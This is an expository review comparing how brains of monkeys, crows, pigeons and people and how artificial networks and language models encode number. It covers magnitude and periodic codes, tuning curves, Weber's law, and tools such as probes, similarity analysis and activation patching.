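# Number codes in neural networks and in brains: how far they converge, and why

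## What is a code for number?

A neural code is a regular relation between some feature of the world and the activity of a nervous system. The term also applies to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connection strengths come from training on examples. In a code for number, the feature is a quantity or a number symbol, and the activity changes predictably when the number changes. Neuroscientists have described such codes in monkeys, crows and people. More recently, researchers have found them in language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Some of these codes look similar, although nobody designed them to be.

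### Seven dots and the numeral "7"

Seven dots on a screen and the written sign "7" both stand for seven, and the two are easy to confuse. Numerosity is the number of items in a set as an observer perceives it without counting or using symbols. A numeral is a written or spoken symbol for a number, such as "17" or "seventeen".

Perceived numerosity is approximate. Barner (2025), in *Numerical Cognition*, gives the example of a picture of 50 apples that flashes up, followed by a picture of 30. Most people can tell that the first showed more. The judgement is harder with 40 against 30, and nearly impossible with 35 against 30. But 100 against 60 is no harder than 50 against 30, because the ratio is the same.

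Numerals do not blur in this way, because 35 and 30 are different symbols. They also depend on a notation. In our place-value system the first 5 of "55" stands for fifty, but Barner notes that other societies have counted in bases 4, 5, 20 and 60. A set of seventeen dots has no last digit, and the numeral 17 ends in 7 only because its writers group by tens.

A monkey looking at dots and a language model processing digits differ in both the kind of system and the kind of input, so either could explain a difference between their number codes. Comparisons are cleaner when both systems receive the same kind of input, for instance monkeys and image-processing networks that both receive dots, or people and language models that both receive numerals.

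Researchers disagree about how much the codes for numerals and for dots overlap within a single brain. In *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Diester and Nieder (2007) trained two monkeys over months to match the numerals 1 to 4 with dots. Afterwards, 157 of 692 prefrontal neurons responded similarly to a numeral and to its quantity, compared with 8 of 437 neurons in the parietal lobe. Evidence from people leans towards separate codes. Recordings from neurosurgical patients, cited in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, showed distinct neurons for dots and for numerals. The brain-imaging study *Cortical representations of numbers and nonsymbolic quantities expand and segregate in children* reports a shared code in five-year-olds but not in eight-year-olds.

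Some researchers would not use the word "number" for the dots. Núñez (2017), in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?*, calls the ability that people share with animals "quantical". He compares it to the sense of balance, which snowboarding requires but which is not an early form of snowboarding. Nieder, in *Number Faculty Is Rooted in Our Biological Heritage*, replies that culture can shape the number faculty only within the brain's limits. The disagreement is partly about words, but it is a good reason not to assume that a code for dots and a code for digits are the same.

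### Three ways to place 17

A magnitude code is any representation in which nearby quantities have similar activity. The simplest kind is linear, with 17 at position 17 and the step from 17 to 18 as long as the step from 1 to 2. In a logarithmic code, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart, so 17 is as far from 34 as 1 is from 2. On a log10 scale, 17 is at 1.23, and the step from 17 to 18 is 0.025, about a twelfth of the 0.301 step from 1 to 2.

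A periodic code repeats at a fixed interval T, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T have the same code. This remainder is called the residue, written n mod T. The residues of 17 are 1 (mod 2), 2 (mod 5) and 7 (mod 10). A circle can represent the code, with the number n at coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). With T = 10, adding 1 moves the point 36 degrees around the circle, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point.

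Real activity is noisy, and each code leads to its own mistakes:

| Code | Position of 17 | Numbers easily mistaken for 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 | 16 and 18, as easily as 1 for 2 |
| Logarithmic (base 10) | 1.23 | 15 to 20, long before 1 passes for 2 |
| Period 2 | residue 1 | every odd number |
| Period 5 | residue 2 | 2, 7, 12, 22, 27 and so on |
| Period 10 | residue 7 | 7, 27, 37, 47 and so on |

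Periods 2, 5 and 10 together identify only a number's last digit. Periods 2 and 5 are enough to do this. For example, an odd number that is two more than a multiple of five must end in 7. Knowing the last digit still leaves a hundred candidates between 0 and 999. A rough magnitude signal can narrow these to one, provided its error stays below five. If the signal gives about 19 and the last digit is 7, the number must be 17.

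In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested the two ingredients separately by filtering each out of the internal activity of GPT-2-XL, an older language model that they had trained further on addition. When they removed the slowly varying, magnitude-like components from one type of layer, the model's sums were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit was still correct. When they removed the short-period components from another type of layer, the errors were smaller than 6.

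The distinction between magnitude codes and periodic codes is not sharp. A circle with a period of 1,000 does not repeat between 0 and 999, and nearby numbers have similar positions on it, so over most of that range it serves as a magnitude code. One system can also use both kinds, so the question of whether a network's code is linear or periodic may have no single answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the number representations of three mid-sized language models as a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line for magnitude with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

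### Tuning curves and Weber's law

Neuroscientists often study a number code one cell at a time, plotting each cell's response against number to get its tuning curve. A peaked curve is highest at the cell's preferred number and falls on either side. A monotonic curve only rises or only falls. The commentary *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* models a rising curve as a·log n + b and a falling one as −c·log n + d, so every doubling of the number shifts the response by the same amount. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found graded responses from 2 to 32 items and suggested that such cells could provide the input to cells with peaked curves, which would make the two types part of one mechanism.

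A single cell's response is not enough to identify a number. If a cell peaks at 4 and its tuning curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, it responds equally to 2 and to 8, and only the pattern of responses across many cells with different peaks distinguishes the two. The units of an artificial network also have tuning curves, which in a periodic code would have repeated peaks, say at 7, 17 and 27.

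In monkeys, crows and people, the peaked curves widen as the preferred number grows, according to the review *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*. This widening matches Weber's law in behaviour, which says that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size. In symbols, ΔS/S = k, where S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest noticeable difference, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 from 12, 50 from 60, and 100 from 120. People are much more precise with up to about four items. In *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, Zanon, Brennan and colleagues (2026) describe a separate system that tracks small sets object by object, though they add that ratio effects sometimes appear with small sets too.

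Behaviour that follows Weber's law can come from either a logarithmic or a linear code, so the law alone does not establish that the code is logarithmic. A logarithmic code produces the law if its noise is the same for all numbers, because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are then equally far apart relative to the noise. A linear code also produces it if the noise grows in proportion to the number. Choices between dot arrays cannot easily separate the two codes, which is one reason to look at the neural activity itself.

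### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long vector whose values are learned in training. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3, which gives each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. The model therefore receives "17" as a single token, not as the digits 1 and 7, and nothing in the list marks it as the neighbour of "18". Any order or periodicity among the embeddings must come from training.

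Other tokenizers split numerals differently. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that the tokenizer in the language model Mistral splits them into separate digits, so studying that model's number code means studying how later layers combine the digits. Those layers also mix in information from the surrounding text, and the code halfway through a model may differ from the code at its input.

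### Probes, RSA and causal interventions

Researchers have three main tools for finding a code in this activity. One is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that they train to read a variable from a network's activity. To test for a period of 10, Fu and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the last digit of a number from its embedding. They correct its accuracy for guessing with κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), where T is the period. This correction is needed because an accuracy of 55 per cent is weak for telling odd from even (κ = 0.1) but respectable for identifying one of ten digits (κ = 0.5).

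When a probe succeeds on numbers it did not see in training, this shows that the information is present in a form a simple readout can reach, but not that the network uses it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the related worry that a powerful probe may itself compute a feature the network never relies on. Probes can also succeed for trivial reasons. Cacioli fitted one to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and it fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer mattered. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but urge care about what can be concluded from its presence alone.

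Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by the pattern of distances between their representations of the same items. Responses to 26 numbers, for example, give 325 pairwise distances. A researcher can correlate these with the corresponding distances in another system, or with the distances that a linear or logarithmic code predicts. RSA is popular for comparing brains with machines because it doesn't require matching individual neurons to network units.

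The weakness of RSA is that large signals mask small ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned an easy and a hard classification, both perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the network's activity and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Under RSA, the network looked very similar to one that performed only the easy task and very different from one that performed only the hard task. In number codes, a strong magnitude signal could similarly hide a weaker periodic one that contributes just as much to the arithmetic.

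A causal intervention changes internal activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, a researcher stores a model's activity at the first number of "17 + 5", runs the model on "32 + 5", and inserts the stored activity at the corresponding point. If the output moves towards 22, the inserted activity carried the information the model needed. Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted their fitted helix in place of the real activity to test whether the helix captures the relevant part of that activity.

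Intervention is the strongest of the three tools, but it too has limits. A positive result holds for one task and one place in the network. A negative result may only mean that the researcher changed the wrong thing, or that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Such precise interventions are also far harder in animals. Diester and Nieder instead compared correct trials with errors, and found that the match between a neuron's responses to numerals and to dots weakened when the monkeys erred. This evidence is suggestive but still correlational. Lampinen and colleagues sensibly speak of a representation only where researchers can reliably decode the information and where intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

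### Common descent, convergence and their causes

Two systems can share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor or because each developed it separately. Biologists call the second case convergence, and Fu and colleagues give the standard example, the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus. It is still unclear which explanation applies to animals' sense of quantity. Zanon and colleagues discuss both and note that anatomical differences between the relevant brain areas of birds, mammals and fish support independent origins. The endbrains of birds and primates have evolved in parallel for over 320 million years, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*.

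An artificial network shares no ancestor with a crow, but it can still acquire traits through something like inheritance. One language model may start from another's weights or train on its outputs. Every language model also learns from text written by people, whose sense of quantity has presumably affected which numbers they write down. If a language model's number code resembles the human one, it could therefore be partly a copy.

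When similar codes result from convergence, there are three broad possible causes: the data, the task and inductive bias. The data may be responsible if, for instance, small numbers are common and large ones rare in everything the systems encounter. The task may also matter, since choosing the larger of two sets requires magnitude, while adding long numbers piece by piece requires residues. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition in base 10, they could read off residues for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they could read off residues for 3, 5 and 15. Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a network it comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and in an animal from anatomy and the energy needed to run a brain. The tokenizer doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories, because it changes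 both the form of the data and, in arithmetic, what the network has to compute.

Researchers can distinguish between the three explanations (data, task and learning system) by retraining networks with one changed and the other two held fixed. A monkey and a language model differ in all three, so a match between their number codes does not, by itself, favour any one explanation.

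## How do animal and human brains represent quantity?

Much of the evidence comes from the delayed match-to-numerosity task. An animal sees a sample picture with some number of dots, remembers the number for about a second, and then sees a test picture. If the numbers match, the animal gets a reward for responding, for instance by letting go of a lever. If they differ, it must wait for a matching picture. The dots change size and position from picture to picture, so remembering the image does not help. During the task, fine electrodes record the electrical impulses of single neurons in the animal's brain.

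### Peaked tuning in monkeys

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded 352 neurons in two rhesus monkeys, in the lateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. With samples of one to five dots, 131 of the neurons responded selectively to number while the sample was visible, and 111 did so during the delay that followed. Each of these neurons responded most to one preferred number, and tuning curves were wider for larger preferred numbers. The monkeys' choices likewise became less precise as the number grew. The average neuron was less precise than the animal, with a tuning curve about 1.5 times as wide on a logarithmic axis as the curve of the monkeys' choices. This ratio was nearly the same for every number. The animals may therefore rely on their most sensitive cells.

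When only the numbers 1 to 5 are tested, a cell that responds most to 1 or 5 might really have a response that falls or rises with number. *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* (Nieder and Merten, 2007) therefore tested numbers up to 30, shown as dots. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 29 per cent were selective for number during the sample and 27 per cent during the delay. All the selective cells had peaked curves, and their preferred numbers covered the whole range, with 1 the most common.

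However, noise can create false peaks. A cell whose true response rises with number will sometimes fire most at 4 instead of 5 by chance. If a researcher then averages all the cells that "prefer" 4, the average has a peak at 4. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* simulated 200 noisy cells with only rising or falling curves and analysed them in the same way as earlier monkey recordings. Nieder and Merten partly guarded against false peaks by determining each cell's preferred number twice, from separate halves of the trials. The two results correlated at about 0.8. But cells that reliably peak at either end of the range would also produce a high correlation, so cells that peak well inside the range are better evidence that the peaks are real.

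The parietal lobe, further back in the brain, also contains peaked cells. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, recorded 247 neurons in its ventral intraparietal area (VIP). Two monkeys saw one to five dots, or a numeral they had learned to associate with a quantity, and then released a handle that many times. While the cue was visible, 8.5 per cent of the neurons were selective for number alone, rising to 34.4 per cent during the planning period that followed. A classifier trained on neural activity from dot trials identified the planned number in numeral trials 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Since dots and numerals called for the same movements, this shared code may represent the planned action more than the symbols.

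Training affects number coding differently in the prefrontal cortex and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). Viswanathan and Nieder (2015), in *Differential Impact of Behavioral Relevance on Quantity Coding*, recorded from both regions before and after monkeys learned to discriminate numerosity. Prefrontal responses to number improved when the monkeys were actively using it. VIP neurons responded much as they had before training, so the task does not create all of the monkey's number code.

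### How rising and falling cells could produce peaks

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), close to VIP, responded differently. Roitman and colleagues recorded 57 neurons there while monkeys moved their eyes to a target. An array of 2 to 32 dots appeared on the side opposite the target, in the part of the visual field to which the neuron responded. The number of dots predicted the size of the juice reward, but the monkeys received the reward whether or not they paid attention to the dots. Firing rose with the number of dots in 14 neurons and fell in 17. The neurons distinguished large numbers as early as small ones, which suggests that they register all the dots at once instead of counting them one by one.

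Roitman and colleagues mention another possible reason why some LIP neurons fire less as the number of dots increases. LIP neurons help to plan eye movements, and if each dot is a possible target, more dots may mean a weaker intention to look at any one of them. This explanation does not apply to the neurons that fire more as the number increases.

Two computer models, one by Dehaene and Changeux and one by Verguts and Fias, derive peaked cells from such monotonic ones. In a simplified version, one unit switches on at three or more dots and another at five or more. The first excites a third unit and the second inhibits it, so the third fires only for three or four dots. If the first two switch on gradually, the third's response is a smooth hump. The peaked units respond to wider ranges at larger numbers if the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Thresholds at 2, 4, 8 and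 16, for example, produce units for 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15 dots.

The circuit needs a threshold or some other nonlinear step between the monotonic cells and the peaked ones, because weighted sums of curves that are linear in log n can never have a peak. For example, adding a rising curve a·log n + b to a falling curve −c·log n + d gives (a − c)·log n + (b + d), which again only rises or only falls.

### Crows, chicks and pigeons

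Peaked number neurons also exist in crows, in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area of the endbrain that researchers regard as the bird counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports recordings from 376 neurons in two crows that matched samples of one to four dots, shown either all together or one after another. While the crows watched the samples, 12 per cent of the neurons were selective for the number of simultaneous dots and 17 per cent for the number of sequential dots, but only 13 neurons were selective for both, about as many as expected by chance. During the delay that followed, 37 neurons responded to the number regardless of how the dots had appeared. In these crows, a format-independent code therefore emerged only once the number had to be remembered.

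The crow data also provide some evidence about the circuitry. Ditz, Fechner and Nieder (2022), in *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon*, pooled 1,136 neurons from three crows, of which 334 were selective for number. The shape of a neuron's impulses indicates whether it probably excites distant cells or inhibits nearby ones. Neighbouring excitatory cells tended to have similar tuning curves (a mean correlation of 0.47). An excitatory cell and an inhibitory neighbour tended to have opposite curves (−0.31), as one would expect if inhibition sharpens the peaks, but there were only 11 such pairs.

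In Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, two crows saw a number from one to five and then pecked that many times. Of 339 NCL neurons, 24 per cent were tuned to the number of pecks the bird was about to make. A classifier could use the activity of the whole population to predict, before the first peck, whether the crow would make one too few or one too many. This ties the code closely to behaviour, but the evidence is still correlational.

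Some of these cells do not depend on number training. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings in which about 12 per cent of NCL neurons were number-selective in crows doing a colour task, and about 11 per cent in young chicks that only watched. The figure for crows trained on number is 18 to 24 per cent. Wu and colleagues caution against comparing these figures closely because the tasks and selection criteria differed. Based on the chick result, the review *Numerosity as a visual property* suggests that number perception may be inborn in vertebrates.

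Wu and colleagues recorded from the entopallium, a visual area that sends signals to the NCL, mostly through intermediate areas. While two pigeons matched one to five dots, 191 of 467 neurons were selective for number. Firing rose with number in 155 of these neurons and fell in the other 36, which became selective about 0.2 seconds later. These monotonic responses fit the models, in which monotonic cells come first and peaked cells later, but the support is indirect because the evidence for the two stages comes from different species.

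| Animal and area | Task | Neurons | Selective for number | Curves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey, prefrontal | match 1–5 dots | 352 | 37% viewing, 32% delay | peaked | Nieder and Miller |
| Monkey, prefrontal | match 1–30 dots | 519 | 29% viewing, 27% delay | peaked | Nieder and Merten |
| Monkey, VIP | make 1–5 movements | 247 | 8.5% viewing, 34% planning | peaked | Seidler and colleagues |
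| Monkey, LIP | look at a target | 57 | 61% viewing | mostly rising or falling | Roitman and colleagues |
| Crow, NCL | make 1–5 pecks | 339 | 24% planning | peaked | Kirschhock and Nieder |
| Pigeon, entopallium | match 1–5 dots | 467 | 41% viewing | rising or falling | Wu and colleagues |

### Recordings from people

Single-neuron recordings from people are rare because they depend on patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Kutter and colleagues published such recordings from the medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the brain, in 2018 and 2023. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* (2026) summarizes the findings from this region and the parietal lobe. The number-selective cells had peaked tuning curves, with preferred numbers between one and five. According to the same article, these samples cover few brain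 regions and only people with neurological illness.

Larger electrodes, which record from whole groups of neurons, give similar results. *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* (van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) reports on three epilepsy patients who viewed displays of one to seven dots, or of twenty. Two of them had parietal sites tuned to number, with a peak at 7 in one patient and at 1 in the other, and these sites did not respond to faces, houses or letters. The third patient had no electrodes over the relevant area.

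Perceptual experiments also test whether people rely on peaked or monotonic channels. In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* (2023), people who had adapted to arrays of 50 dots underestimated smaller arrays and overestimated larger ones. Many channels with different peaks would produce this effect, because adaptation would weaken the responses of channels near 50 and push estimates away from 50 in both directions. A pair of opposed rising and falling channels would shift all estimates the same way. The effect extended from 10 to 250 dots, so the channels must be very broad. It is unclear how they relate to the narrower tuning of single neurons.

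People and monkeys are also about equally precise when people cannot count. According to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, 20 adults and two monkeys had the same average Weber fraction, 0.55, for 4 to 30 dots. Two crows had a much larger one, 1.42, but their comparisons were easier and may not have required as much precision.

### A compressed scale or a noisier one?

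As the previous section explained, a logarithmic scale with constant noise and a linear scale whose noise grows with number both lead to Weber's law. The best-known defenders of the linear account are the psychologists Gallistel and Gelman, who call this growth in noise "scalar variability".

The two accounts predict differently shaped curves. Take a cell that prefers 8 and responds half as strongly to 4. If its curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, the other half-strength point is 16, since 4 is half of 8 and 16 is double. On a linear axis, this curve is skewed, with one half-strength point 4 units below the peak and the other 8 units above it. If the curve is instead symmetrical on a linear axis, the other half-strength point is 12.

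Nieder and Miller compared the accounts by fitting symmetrical bell curves to their data on several axes. For neurons during the sample period, the average fit (r², where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on a linear axis and 0.89 on a logarithmic one, and during the delay it was 0.84 on the linear axis and 0.96 on the logarithmic one. The curves grew wider with number on the linear axis but stayed almost constant in width on the logarithmic one.

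For the monkeys' choices, the fits were 0.93 and 0.98. The difference was statistically reliable but small, because a slightly lopsided curve is still close to a bell shape. It was larger in Nieder and Merten's wider range, at 0.76 against 0.92. Even then, choices are weak evidence about the underlying code, because several processing stages lie between the dots and the response, and compression at any of them could make the choices look compressed.

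The recordings favour a compressed scale but do not establish that it is exactly logarithmic. A cube-root scale, which is also compressed, fitted Nieder and Miller's neurons almost as well as a logarithmic one (0.86 during the sample and 0.93 during the delay). Nieder and Merten found no significant difference between the compressed scales, and in Wu and colleagues' pigeons the differences were small and inconsistent. Roitman and colleagues concluded that their LIP data did not strongly support either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

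A linear scale with suitably skewed noise would fit the recordings equally well, because any curve on a logarithmic axis can be redrawn on a linear one. The logarithmic account is simpler, which is a reasonable ground for preferring it. The recordings count against a linear scale with symmetrical noise. They also count against Gallistel and Gelman's assumption that most of the imprecision arises in memory, because Nieder and Miller found the compression already present during viewing and no stronger during the delay. One proposal is that brains compress number because this gives more precision to the small numbers they encounter most often.

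### Placing numbers on a line

Researchers have also looked for a compressed scale by asking people to place numbers on a line whose ends stand for, say, 1 and 100. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann, 2012) reviews this work. Young children place small numbers too far apart and large ones too close together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. Their placements become mostly linear between kindergarten and fourth grade.

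Dehaene and colleagues (2008) gave a similar task to the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words, and reported a logarithmic pattern. They concluded that people everywhere intuitively map numbers onto a line, logarithmically at first and linearly with education. Núñez and colleagues object that in 13 of the 35 runs, participants tended to use only the two ends of the line. Such answers sort numbers into "small" and "large" but show no distances between them. They could also distort the average. If some people switch from the left end to the right after 2 and others after 3 or 4, the average placement rises gradually and flattens out, even though nobody used a graded scale.

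Núñez and colleagues then tested the Yupno, who live in the mountains of Papua New Guinea and have number words beyond twenty but do not practise precise measurement. The 14 unschooled adults in the main test first showed that they understood the words for 1 to 10 by picking out the right number of fruits. When asked to place numbers on a 22-centimetre line, they used only the ends, whether the numbers were presented as spoken words, dots or tones. Six Yupno with more schooling used the whole line, but still favoured the ends more than a group of ten adults from California did.

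This is good evidence that people can understand exact numbers without spontaneously laying them out along a line. The samples are small, and unschooled adults may have understood the task differently from the experimenters. But that possibility partly supports the objection, because a task that depends on familiarity with rulers cannot reveal an intuition that comes before culture. The Yupno may still have a compressed neural code for dots. Placing numbers on a line means turning an internal quantity into a position in space, and culture can shape that step without changing the neurons' tuning.

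### Number, or area and density?

Pictures with more dots usually also have more dark area, a longer total outline and closer spacing. A neuron that responds to one of these features could be mistaken for a number neuron, so experimenters hold features constant in some of the pictures. They cannot hold all of them constant at once. If n dots of equal size share a fixed total area, their total outline grows with √n, so it doubles from 4 dots to 16. If the total outline is fixed instead, the total area is proportional to 1/n, so 16 dots cover a quarter of the area that 4 dots cover.

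To separate number from other visual features, researchers usually control one feature at a time in separate sets of pictures and count only neurons whose response to number stays the same across sets. Nieder and Merten did this for area and density, and the crow experiments used similar controls. Roitman and colleagues varied the number of pixels, dot size, density and colour. Of these, only colour had a significant effect on the neurons they tested. Neurons that responded more to larger numbers fired about 15 more impulses per second for red dots than for green or blue ones, compared with a change of about 24 impulses per second across the range of numbers. The effect of number remained after the researchers accounted for colour, so these cells carry information about both.

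Even with standard controls, an animal can appear to judge number when it is using other cues. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) describes an experiment in which bees seemed to learn number in a conventional task, and their choices showed the usual signs of numerical judgement, but further tests showed that they had relied on continuous features. Behaviour that follows Weber's law isn't enough to show that an animal is responding to number, because judgements of size and duration follow it too.

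In a newer version of the objection, some researchers have proposed that number perception really reflects density or contrast energy, which is roughly the amount of fine light-dark detail in an image. But according to *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025), people judge number faster and more accurately than they judge such features. Wu and colleagues cite brain-imaging work by Paul and colleagues in which early visual areas in people followed a measure of contrast energy more closely than number. Using the same measure, Wu and colleagues found the reverse in the pigeon entopallium. The two explanations may therefore apply at different stages of processing, with early areas supplying a rough image signal from which later areas derive number.

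The controls make it unlikely that any one of these features explains the peaked cells, but they cannot rule out every combination of features. Wu and colleagues also tested only one control per session, so they did not test any single pigeon neuron with all the controls.

### Did birds and mammals arrive at the code separately?

Crows and monkeys have similar number neurons, which is surprising because their brains are built so differently. Ditz and colleagues explain that the mammalian cortex has six layers and grows from the upper part of the pallium, the roof of the embryonic endbrain. The corresponding areas in birds are clusters of cells that grow from a lower part, and their excitatory and inhibitory cells belong to classes with no counterpart in the mammalian cortex. The two lineages separated before either structure existed, which suggests that each independently developed cells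 with the same peaked, widening tuning.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because a new structure can take over an old function. All vertebrates have a tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals directly from the eyes, and Lorenzi and colleagues suggest it could make quick, rough judgements of number. The pigeon entopallium is part of the pathway through the tectum. A common ancestor could have passed on a rough sense of quantity in these older regions, with the NCL and the prefrontal cortex each refining it later. Lorenzi and colleagues also note that most of the direct neural evidence comes from primates and one kind of bird.

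The similarity may also come partly from the experiments. Most of the crow and monkey recordings come from Nieder and his collaborators, who used nearly the same task, pictures and criteria for selecting cells in both species. This makes the species easy to compare, but any bias in the method would affect both. The results from the untrained crows and the chicks make it unlikely that training alone produces the resemblance.

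Birds and mammals may also be less independent than their anatomy suggests. Ditz and colleagues point out that the sensory areas of both have similar circuits, with layers and columns, despite their different origins. If such circuits favour peaked tuning, they could explain the shared code. Reports of number-tuned units in artificial vision networks suggest that many visual systems may even develop peaked tuning easily. In that case, the code would be more likely to have arisen separately in birds and mammals, but we would learn less about number in particular from the match.

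Recordings from fish, amphibians and reptiles would help distinguish between these possibilities. Zanon and colleagues describe early work that found number-related activity in the zebrafish pallium. Finding the same tuning in single cells there, or in the tectum, would strengthen the case for common ancestry, particularly if the code appears in regions that the last common ancestor already had.

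## Do brains use periodic codes for numbers?

The number neurons found in monkeys, crows and people carry magnitude codes, not periodic ones. The best-established periodic code in the brain represents an animal's location. The closest evidence for a periodic number code comes from people's responses to odd and even digits.

### The distance effect

Numerals are a natural place to look for periodicity because a written number, unlike a set of dots, has a last digit. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, timed people as they pressed a key on the side where the larger of two digits appeared. They responded faster when the digits were further apart in value, a result known as the distance effect. For example, people compare 9 and 5 faster than 6 and 5 (Ballan, 2012, *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison*).

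A magnitude code easily explains why people compare two digits faster when their values are further apart, because digits that are close in value have similar activity and are harder to tell apart. Moyer and Landauer considered two explanations that do not involve such a code. If people had memorized the answer for every pair, there would be no obvious reason for distant pairs to be faster, and if they counted the steps from one digit to the other, distant pairs should be slower.

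*A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (Valério, Debray and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sophisticated version of the memory explanation as a rival account. In this version, each number is a node in a network of associations, and numbers that often occur together have stronger links. The strength of the links then produces the distance effect. Whichever account is right, the task can provide little evidence about periodic codes, because knowing that 5 is odd and 8 is even does not help anyone decide which is larger.

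### Odd and even digits

In a more open task, Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham (1975) asked adults to judge how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 were, showing the numbers as digits, words or dots. They analyzed the judgments with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the most similar ones are closest together. The map reflected magnitude, but also parity (whether a number is odd or even) and powers of two and three. However, there were only four participants, and *Beyond Magnitude*, by Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, points out that all of them were Shepard's colleagues or students at Stanford.

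Murphy and colleagues ran a similar study with 23 undergraduates and 9 graduate students in mathematics and computer science. On each trial, a participant saw three digits and decided which of two was more similar to the third. The researchers made a map of the digits from each group's answers. They then tested whether a classifier trained on the other digits could tell from a digit's position whether it was small or large, and whether it was odd or even. On the undergraduates' map, the classifier got size right for seven of the nine digits from 1 to 9, but parity right for none. On the graduate students' map, it got size right for four and parity right for seven.

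The undergraduates' score of zero, which is worse than chance, could come from the uneven training set rather than from their having odd and even reversed. Leaving out an even digit leaves five odd digits and three even ones for training, so a classifier with no other information will guess "odd" and be wrong. All these scores are rough because there are only nine digits.

The undergraduates in the earlier experiment knew about parity, and their instructions had mentioned odd and even numbers, but they still relied mainly on size. When Murphy and colleagues told a new group of 23 to ignore magnitude, the classifier sorted all nine digits correctly into odd and even. It also sorted eight of them correctly by size, so the participants had not managed to ignore magnitude.

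Children start to use parity later than magnitude. In a 1983 study by Miller and Gelman, which Murphy and colleagues summarize, kindergarteners and third graders grouped numbers only by magnitude, while sixth graders and adults also used parity. This suggests that people's sensitivity to parity comes from schooling rather than from the sense of quantity they share with monkeys and crows.

### A brain response to parity

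Judgements of similarity are deliberate, so they leave open whether the brain registers parity when nobody asks about it. Guillaume, Poncin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information*, tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Twenty-three adults watched for colour changes in a small diamond while digits flashed past at ten per second. In one condition every eighth digit was even and the rest were odd, or the other way around. If the brain distinguishes the two categories, the EEG should contain a rhythm at the rate of the change, 1.25 times per second. (This rhythm is periodic in time. It does not mean that the code is periodic in number.)

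The researchers also tested small digits against large ones and, as a control, compared two arbitrary groups (1, 4, 6, 9 and 2, 3, 7, 8). Over the right rear of the head, the average response was 2.50 for parity, 2.01 for magnitude and 1.23 for the control. Values above 1.82 were statistically significant. Parity and magnitude both produced stronger responses than the control but did not differ reliably from each other.

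The brain may have been responding to the shapes of the digits rather than to parity. Three of the four even digits contain a closed loop (4, 6 and 8), but only one odd digit does (9). The groups in the magnitude and control conditions have the same imbalance, so loops alone cannot explain why the response to parity was stronger. The control is also weaker because participants saw only half as many control sequences. An average over fewer sequences is noisier, which makes any response harder to detect.

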